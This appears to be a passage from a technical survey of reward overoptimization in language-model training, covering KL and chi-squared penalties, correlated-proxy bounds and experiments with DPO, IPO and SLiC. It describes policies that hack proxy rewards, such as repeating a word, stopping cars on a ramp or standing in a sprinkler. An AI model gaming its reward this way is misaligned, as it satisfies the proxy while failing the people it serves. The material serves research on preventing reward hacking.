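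The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of (density ratio − 1)². This equals the average density ratio under the trained policy, minus one. In the example it is about 0.001 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹², so any ordinary limit on chi-squared would rule this policy out. KL stays small because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which is only 34.5 for these responses.

Kwa and colleagues extended their proof to language models by reweighting whole responses by their scores. They also proved that when the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in it goes to zero as KL does. A policy built this way can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and be no better than the reference policy.

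The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. The researchers thought that reward and KL would probably both keep growing under a fixed penalty, which might still let the true reward rise. But under a KL budget, they expected the true reward to end up close to where it started, because once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

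The researchers produced the effect deliberately with PPO and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. A reward model's score served as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error based on how often a response used the word "the". The algorithm adjusted β to target a KL of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they repeated it a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers note that capping the reward would have prevented this. But a cap can cause its own errors if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading stocks.

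Other ways of selecting for high proxy reward have the same problem. In a simulation of best-of-N sampling with N up to 65,536, the true reward varied twice as much as the error. With normal errors, the true reward of the chosen sample rose steadily with N. With errors from lognormal or Student's t-distributions, it rose and then declined, and in five of six cases the decline began at an N of around 100 to 1,000. When the sum of two independent quantities is extremely large, it is usually because the one with the heavier tail is extremely large. With heavy-tailed errors, choosing the sample with the highest proxy reward therefore eventually means choosing the one with the largest error.

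### Light tails and independent errors

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the average true reward rises as the KL penalty's coefficient β falls, and it grows without limit if the true reward has no upper bound. This happens because the weight exp(proxy reward/β) splits into separate factors for true reward and error, as in the normal example in the section on the 2022 experiment. The distribution of true reward therefore changes exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. The errors' tails must be lighter than exponential, because with an exponential tail the weights no longer have a finite sum once β is small enough. Kwa and colleagues state this result as a theorem. The last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion, but the factoring argument proves the result.

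Whether the proxy's error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the error's tails. In the paper's example, the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward, yet optimization still stops helping. The true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it includes normal noise with a variance of 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward of the top-scoring responses approaches 1, because responses near the upper edge of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to score that high. It never exceeds 1, however strict the selection. The paper incorrectly says that this average falls back to 0.

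### The tails of real reward models

A reward model's errors are hard to observe directly, so the researchers examined its scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although a heavy tail in the error could in principle cancel one in the true reward. The researchers tested an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and Starling 7B-alpha (7 billion).

They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

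Random samples rarely have extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreaking method that repeatedly replaces tokens with others that raise the score. The best input it found scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward. The researchers expected a policy with the same KL to gain far more by sampling only from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses.

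These results are reassuring about moderately rare errors. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about errors with a probability of one in a million, let alone 10⁻¹⁸. The search could in principle find such errors, but it covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and was run on only one of the two models.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, and that responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones. If errors depend on quality, light tails alone do not guarantee that a KL penalty will help.

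### A definition based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues do not assume light tails or independence. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior. This excludes, for example, the negative of the true reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

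This definition of reward hacking is narrower than overoptimization. In the earlier illustrative curve for Gao and colleagues' formula, overoptimization begins at 20 nats, but reward hacking begins at about 148 nats, where the policy becomes worse than its starting point.

### From correlation to a guarantee

The correlation is written ρ here, because r already stands for reward. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Let g be the rescaled true reward and p the rescaled proxy. The average of p × g under the reference policy is then ρ. Define

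e = p − ρ × g

which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the reference policy, e has an average of 0, and the average of e² is

1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

Now let w be the density ratio of a response. The average of e under the trained policy is the average of w × e under the reference policy. Since e averages zero there, subtracting 1 from w changes nothing:

average of e under π = average of (w − 1) × e under π_ref

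By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence χ², so

average of e under π ≤ √[χ² × (1 − ρ²)]

The left side is the gain in proxy reward minus ρ times the gain in true reward. Rearranging gives the bound:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × {gain in proxy reward − √[(1 − ρ²) × χ²]}

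Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proof holds however the errors relate to quality, and its only condition on the tails is that both variances are finite. The policy must also never give a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

The factor 1/ρ does not make the guarantee stronger for poorer proxies. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, this time to p alone, bounds the gain in proxy reward by √χ². The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore at most 0.27 × √χ² when ρ = 0.5 and 0.63 × √χ² when ρ = 0.9.

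This also explains why a limit on chi-squared divergence can prevent large gains in a heavy-tailed proxy reward while a limit on KL cannot. If the proxy's variance is finite, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence cannot have a large gain in proxy reward. Some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance, and for those even a limit on chi-squared does not bound the gain.

The bound leads to a training objective. The developer maximizes

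average proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). A better-correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. If the policy's score on this objective ends up higher than the reference policy's, its true reward must also be higher.

### Who knows the correlation

To set λ, the developer has to know ρ, which requires the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's responses. This is easier to get than the true reward everywhere, and human ratings could provide an estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that the correlation is at least 1 − ε if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. But most reward models learn from comparisons, which do not directly give a squared error. Aouad and colleagues note that work of this kind takes the preference data as given, so it does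 not show how many comparisons a developer would need to reach a particular correlation.

Extreme errors make the estimated correlation unreliable. If the proxy in the earlier example is perfect apart from its errors of one million, and the true reward has a variance of 1, the errors add 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁶ to the proxy's variance, and the correlation is about 0.9999995. The bound gives the right answer for this true correlation. The policy has gained 1,000 points of proxy reward, the deduction is √(10⁻⁶ × 10¹²) = 1,000, and the guaranteed gain is zero. But no practical sample could distinguish this correlation from a perfect one. A developer who checked 10,000 responses would almost certainly see no errors, estimate the correlation as exactly 1, and set the penalty to zero.

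### When the guarantee is empty

The bound is useful only when it is above zero, and for language models this restricts it to small changes. In an earlier example, the proxy was g + z and the gold reward was g + z − 0.2z², where z was the standardized length of a response. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.98. At a KL of 1 nat, the gold reward has risen by 1.8 points, and the bound guarantees a rise of at least 1.35. Past about 2.4 nats, the bound is below zero, although the gold reward continues to rise until 25 nats.

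As KL grows, the bound soon stops guaranteeing improvement, because chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1. A policy at 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. With ρ = 0.9, its proxy reward would have to rise by 65 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement. Under Mroueh's limit, a proxy with normally distributed scores can rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations at that KL. Together, the two limits give the largest KL at which the bound could still be above zero for such a proxy.

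| Correlation ρ | Largest KL with a possible guarantee (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 6.5 |

The summarization policy that Stiennon and colleagues chose had a KL divergence of 18 nats. The bound gives no guarantee for a policy with that much divergence, even if its reward model had a correlation of 0.99 with people's judgments.

The bound can also be uninformative for small changes. For every value of ρ, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet the bound is not above zero for any policy. In these cases, much of the proxy's variance comes from differences between starting states, which the policy cannot influence. The same would happen with a reward model that generally gives higher scores on some prompts than on others. Training on comparisons leaves such differences arbitrary, because labelers compare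 only responses to the same prompt.

A simple remedy for language models is to subtract from each reward its average for that prompt before computing the correlation. The proof still works because a policy cannot change which prompts it receives. The correlation then reflects only how well the proxy ranks responses to the same prompt. In the first constructed case, this raises the correlation to 1 because the two rewards agree on which action is better.

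### Tasks with many steps

The full theorem covers tasks in which each action affects what the agent encounters next. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, the frequencies of states and actions that Karwowski and colleagues also used. The alternative is to compare the actions the two policies would take in the same state and average over the states the trained policy visits.

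A small difference in actions can lead to a large difference in where the agent ends up. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions in that state is only 0.004 nats. After 100 steps, the chance of still being in the safe state is 37% for the reference policy and 13% for the trained one. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that a penalty on average action divergence cannot guarantee that true reward improves. This holds for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence (the family of distances built from a convex function of the density ratio), however the penalty is scaled.

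When a language model gives a single response to a prompt, the two measures are the same, because the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action. The researchers expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

An occupancy measure is difficult to compute, so the group trained a discriminator network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. When the discriminator is trained well, its output is the logarithm of the density ratio. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from each reward. They had to clip this penalty because training failed without clipping, and they had to discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. Clipping weakens the penalty where the density ratio is largest, which is where the theory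 depends on it most.

### Results in five environments

The group tested four simulated tasks and one language model. In all five cases, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the reference policy, and training on the proxy without a penalty made the true reward much lower.

- **Traffic:** Self-driving cars merge with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a car stops on the on-ramp so that highway traffic can move faster.
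- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The policy doses insulin for a simulated patient. The true reward measures health, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **Gridworld:** A robot waters tomatoes. It can raise the proxy by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- **Language model:** A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy trains on a 70-million-parameter proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provides the gold reward.

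The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better, so numbers closer to zero are better in the first three columns.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
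| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

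In the simulated tasks, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy usually mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, both occupancy penalties improved on the reference policy, while penalties on actions gave no real improvement. Chi-squared had a higher median than KL in 8 of the 13 direct comparisons, including all four that used states and actions together. The difference was largest in the gridworld. KL gave the best result in the pandemic task, but that policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

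The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, so these results assume ideal tuning. A developer without access to the true reward would care more about how well a penalty works when its strength is somewhat wrong, and the language-model results are relevant to that.

| Coefficient | Gold reward with KL | Gold reward with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
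| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 16.13 |

With chi-squared, the policy beat the reference policy's 16.37 at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100. With KL, it did so at only two, which differ by a factor of about three. At their best coefficients, the two divergences differed by only 0.13 points.

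GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, also compared the trained policies' responses with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. Chi-squared's main advantage here was reliability. Its five runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one ended in reward hacking. The group compared finished policies and did not plot gold reward against distance, so these results cannot show whether an earlier checkpoint from a KL run would have done as well.

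The language-model experiment also departed from the theory. It penalized the chi-squared divergence instead of its square root. For each sampled response, the researchers added λ × (w + 1/w − 2) to the training loss for chi-squared and λ × (log w + 1/w − 1) for KL. Averaged over the policy's responses, these expressions equal the two divergences, but their gradients do not average to the right gradients because they ignore how an update changes which responses the policy samples. The gradient of the KL term is (1 − 1/w) × ∇log π, and its average under the policy is minus the average of ∇log π under the reference policy. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), whereas the usual penalty is KL(π‖π_ref).

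The reversed divergence mainly discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference policy often gives. It is even less sensitive to rare responses that become common. In the example with errors of one million, it is only 0.001 nats. The chi-squared term includes the same reversed gradient plus half of the true chi-squared gradient, and the latter restrains such responses. The experiment therefore compared chi-squared with an unusual form of KL, and an ordinary KL penalty might have been more reliable.

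## Overoptimization in methods that train directly on preferences, from 2024

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs with a method such as DPO. In 2024, researchers found that these methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. Quality rises and then falls as KL increases, much as it does in RLHF.

### From the penalized optimum to a loss on pairs

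DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it cancels, leaving

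r(w) − r(l) = β × Δ, where Δ = log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]

The margin Δ measures how much training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability of the labeler's choice becomes 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and DPO trains the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward predicts a 90% preference only when Δ reaches about 22, which means training has multiplied the odds of w against l by about 3.6 billion.

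Two other methods use the same margin with a different loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google introduced one in *SLiC-HF* (2023), shortly before DPO appeared. The other is identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed later in 2023. The loss for each pair is

DPO: log(1 + exp(−βΔ))

IPO: (βΔ − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − βΔ)

Papers often write the IPO loss with a target of 1/(2β) for Δ instead of the 1/β implied here, but the two forms differ only in the scale of β. The original SLiC loss compares the policy's own probabilities for the two responses and uses a separate term to keep the policy near the reference policy.

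With DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss, although by less and less. IPO has a target margin and penalizes overshooting it. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1/β. The differences matter most when labelers agree. The table gives the margin that minimizes each loss when many labelers compare the same two responses and β is 0.1.

| Share preferring w | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
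| 75% | 11.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 10 or more |

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so every pair looks like the last row. If the policy is flexible enough to fit all the labels, DPO has no finite optimum at any β, and the length of training limits the margin.

### Why dropping the reward model looked safer

DPO is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. It never generates or scores a response during training, so the policy cannot search for responses that a reward model overrates. It also needs much less compute than PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO matched or beat PPO with almost no tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC was also competitive with PPO, even with feedback collected on a different model's responses.

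Developers soon used DPO or its variants to train Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The textbook also reports that DPO caught on only after practitioners discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. A low learning rate keeps the policy near its starting point, so the need for one may have been an early sign that DPO requires a limit besides β. The DPO paper noted a slight drop in performance late in one run and raised the possibility that this was overoptimization.

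The reward model had also been limiting optimization, because a reward model with limited capacity gives finite scores even when every label favors the same response. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes Azar and colleagues' argument that training without a reward model loses this regularization, so a DPO policy can end up always giving the same response. Their remedy, IPO, is derived from a different objective, the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the best policy under this objective is at most 1/β nats from the reference policy.

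### Why β does not set the KL divergence

That limit holds for IPO's objective but not for its loss on a finite set of pairs. All three losses depend only on Δ, which compares two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO can therefore keep the ratio of two responses' probabilities close to its original value without keeping either probability close to its own. The effect can be large, as in a hypothetical prompt with three responses, of which labelers have compared only the first two.

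| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Never compared | Δ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| B | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0.69 | 4.33 |

Policies A and B have the same loss at every β under all three methods. An ordinary KL penalty would differ between them, because it is an average over the policy's own responses and policy B nearly always gives the third response.

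In practice β still affects the KL, because it determines how large the margin Δ grows before the updates fade. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to β/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which falls to about 1% of its initial value when βΔ is around 5. That is a margin of 50 at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore usually leads to a larger KL, but the relation depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how the network generalizes to responses outside the data.

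### Humped curves without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, is the main test of whether direct methods overoptimize. The researchers first trained Pythia models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained the models on 92,000 preference pairs from Stiennon and colleagues, with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for one epoch (about 720 updates). The gold reward was how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

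For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. With a small β, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies mostly did best after only a quarter of the epoch, about 180 updates. The win rate then declined while the KL kept growing, and the smaller models behaved similarly. The decline began before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so the usual practice of training for one epoch doesn't prevent it.

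At the same β, IPO ended with a lower KL than DPO or SLiC and seemed less prone to overoptimization. The lower KL alone is not an advantage, since raising β would also lower DPO's KL. But the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO policies showed little or no decline at any β, which gives some support to IPO's fixed target. The smallest model did badly with every method. It reached a much higher KL than the larger models at the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

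The researchers fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to their results, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which has the same shape as the 2022 formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data support a curve with a single peak in √KL, but they can't show which of the two formulas is right. Individual points are also uncertain, because a win rate of 50% measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

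Rafailov and colleagues did not test whether β and early stopping are interchangeable for direct methods, although the same experiment could have done so. They had finished policies at seven values of β and four intermediate checkpoints from the runs. They fitted curves to all of these together, but did not compare a weakly penalized run stopped early with a strongly penalized run that ended at the same KL.

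They also trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on Bai and colleagues' dialogue data to check whether the pattern held beyond Pythia and summaries. DPO and SLiC again gave curves that rose and then fell.

### Length, and why the training loss is a poor guide

Policies trained with direct methods exploit some of the same features as policies trained against a reward model. Park and colleagues had found earlier that DPO's responses keep getting longer during training, even after the win rate stops improving. Rafailov and colleagues tested Park's length correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. So length is only one of the features the policies overuse.

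They also measured how well response length predicted implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more at small KL than at large. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses.

The implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs can be measured without new labels, but it was a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, entirely because larger models were better at both tasks. The training loss was no better as a guide.

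This can happen because the implicit reward measures changes from the reference policy, while the responses a user sees depend on the policy's own probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes a related point about IPO. Suppose that the target margin is 5 and the reference policy gives the rejected response e⁸ times the probability of the preferred one. A policy with zero loss then classifies the pair correctly but is still e³ times as likely to write the rejected response.

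### What the pairs leave undetermined

With a direct method, the policy is also the reward model, so an error about unfamiliar responses immediately changes how often the policy gives them. Rafailov and colleagues argue that preference data do little to constrain such errors, because any dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses.

Their example has one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons of y₁ and y₂, in which labelers made opposite choices. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as for 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and in the limit for 0, 0 and 1, where the policy always gives the response that no labeler compared.

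The contradiction in the labels gives DPO a finite optimum, but the loss can fail to determine the policy even without it. The labels in the earlier table were consistent, and the loss still couldn't distinguish policy A from policy B. This is because multiplying the probabilities of both compared responses by the same number doesn't change Δ. If that number is less than 1, the freed probability moves to other responses.

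The researchers then trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a branching tree, using three demonstrations and one preference pair. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the pair. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results, as one would expect if the loss has many optima. However, such a tiny dataset exaggerates the problem, and a large language model generalizes in ways that a small network on a tree does not.

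Dai and colleagues describe the decline under DPO as overfitting to the training set and treat it as a different problem from exploiting a reward model. The early peaks don't fit the simplest version of this view, in which the policy memorizes comparisons it has seen repeatedly. But the two accounts overlap, because a policy can fit a loss with many optima without learning what people prefer.

### When preferred responses become less likely

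The preferred responses in the data often become less probable during training, which at first looks like a fault. The loss permits it as long as the rejected responses lose more. Part of the decline is also unavoidable. If the reference policy has learned to imitate the preferred responses, the average log ratio on those responses is approximately

average over y from π_ref of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref‖π)

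This is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the square root of this reversed KL, the win rate again rose and then fell. It therefore improved with some decline in likelihood but worsened when the decline was large.

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues object that the reference policy more plausibly resembles all the responses in the data, rejected ones included. They explain the decline as extrapolation. Suppose that three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 because each contains more of some good quality than the last, and that labelers compare only the first two. A policy that recognizes the quality learns to favor it, and its probabilities might go from one third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data have become less likely, and the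 policy has improved. (The reward weights in the paper's own version are the wrong way round, so that its unseen response is the worst of the three.)

Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 features, only half of which appeared in the data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best unseen response. When the policy instead represented 500 responses as unrelated items, DPO still raised the probability of unseen responses, even though their rewards were arbitrary. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses can therefore be good or bad, depending on which responses gain probability.

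Shi, Land and colleagues studied the question with much larger policies in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R on two preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, a public set of 62,600 pairs. They tested DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC at six settings each, and used a separate reward model to compare the policies' responses to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

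Performance was usually best when the preferred responses had a middling likelihood. Some of the policies with the largest gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses did worse, especially with DPO and IPO after 1,000 updates (about half an epoch of UltraFeedback). A quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and performance with about 25% less error than a straight line, but a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, so the position of the best policies is better evidence that a middling likelihood works best. Policies that kept the likelihood high recalled facts better on two question-answering tests, while those with a lower likelihood wrote more varied responses. Some developers add a term that keeps preferred responses likely, but in these experiments it helped only to the extent that it moved the likelihood towards the middle.

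Shi and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no labels. At each position in a response, they measured the entropy over the ten most probable next tokens. If there were only two tokens, and the probability of the one that continues the preferred response fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the entropy would rise from 0.47 to 1 bit. If that probability fell further, to 0.1, the entropy would return to 0.47 bits because the other token would dominate. With DPO and IPO, the entropy often began to fall at about the same point in training as the win probability. With the SLiC loss, the entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was that the ten most probable tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. They suggest stopping when the entropy drops below a threshold, which a developer would still have to choose.

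### Training on the policy's own responses

Direct methods can train offline, on a fixed dataset of comparisons, or online. In the online version, the policy generates pairs of responses as it trains, a preference model picks the better one in each pair, and the policy learns from these new comparisons. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two versions in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the IPO loss for both, so that the source of the pairs was the only planned difference.

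Their design follows the 2022 experiment. A preference model with 11 billion parameters provided the gold labels for four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The policies and the proxy preference model had 770 million parameters. The proxy was trained on the same gold-labeled pairs as the offline policies, so the online policies received no additional information about the gold model's preferences.

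Both versions overoptimized, but the online policies generally had a higher win rate at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The differences were largest for summaries and helpfulness. The result is stronger because the researchers tuned the offline runs over several learning rates, training lengths and values of β but used a single setting online.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better than offline training because it covers more responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but putting them in random order removed most of the advantage, except on the chatbot data. So the policy needed to learn from responses close to those it was currently giving, and having the right responses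 somewhere in the dataset was not enough.

Better responses did not close the gap either. Offline training on a dataset of responses from a fully trained online policy barely improved on the starting model. Datasets in which at least one response in each pair came from the starting model worked better. This makes sense if a policy learns most from comparisons between responses it might produce.

As classifiers, the offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs, while the online policies did no better than chance. The online policies nevertheless wrote better responses. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell in every run, most sharply in the offline ones. These results agree with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that classification accuracy is a poor guide to quality.

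To test whether comparing pairs caused the problem, Tang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate only the better response in each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets. But training on a shuffled copy of the online data now worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter more for losses that make one response more likely and another less likely.

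Online training, in which a policy learns from its own responses, is not sufficient for good results. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO won 62% of comparisons against one trained with PPO, an online method.

### Larger models

Most of the detailed curves come from small models. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger models. Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison of online and offline policies at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Peak quality improved with size, but both versions still overoptimized, and the offline policies caught up only slowly. With shuffled online data, the gap between offline and online policies narrowed much more on two of the three datasets tested at these sizes. The order of the training data may therefore matter less for large policies, as long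 as the data contain suitable responses.

The largest policies in these experiments, from Shi and colleagues, have 35 billion parameters, but the researchers tracked likelihood instead of KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes direct methods as more susceptible to overoptimization than standard RLHF, with performance falling as the policy drifts from the reference policy. Developers have applied DPO to much larger models, such as Nemotron-4 340B, which shows that the method is usable at this scale but not where quality peaks or how steeply it falls afterwards.

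### Where the KL divergence is measured

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the difference between DPO and RLHF. Both start from the same penalized objective, but RLHF estimates the KL from the policy's own responses during training. DPO applies the penalty only through the implicit reward on responses in the dataset, so the penalty has no effect on responses outside the dataset.

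Their proof uses coverage, which describes how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy. Global coverage means that no policy has a density ratio to the reference policy above some constant. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. They proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

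An example based on their construction shows how DPO can fail. Two responses have equal rewards, and the reference policy gives each a probability of almost exactly 0.5, so it is already the best policy available. It practically never gives a third response. Suppose training leaves the implicit rewards of the first two responses 0.01 points too low. At β = 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by exp(−0.01/0.1) = 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. If the reference policy gives this response a probability of 10⁻¹², the KL is 2.3 nats. If the reference policy never gives it, the KL is infinite. The third response could be arbitrarily bad, even though the implicit reward is almost perfect on every response in the data.

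RLHF rules out the infinite case, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The best penalized policy scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its average reward can be higher by at most 2R, so

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

This limit is loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, it allows 200 nats, far more than the 19 nats at which Stiennon and colleagues' policy ended with that β. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy under the penalty, which real runs often fail to do. It is still useful because it shows that a penalty on the policy's own responses restrains the policy everywhere, while DPO's penalty restrains it only where there are data.

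Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data is consistent with an explanation based on coverage. Song and colleagues analyzed which policies are compatible with the data and left out how training reaches them, which is all that the order of the data affects.

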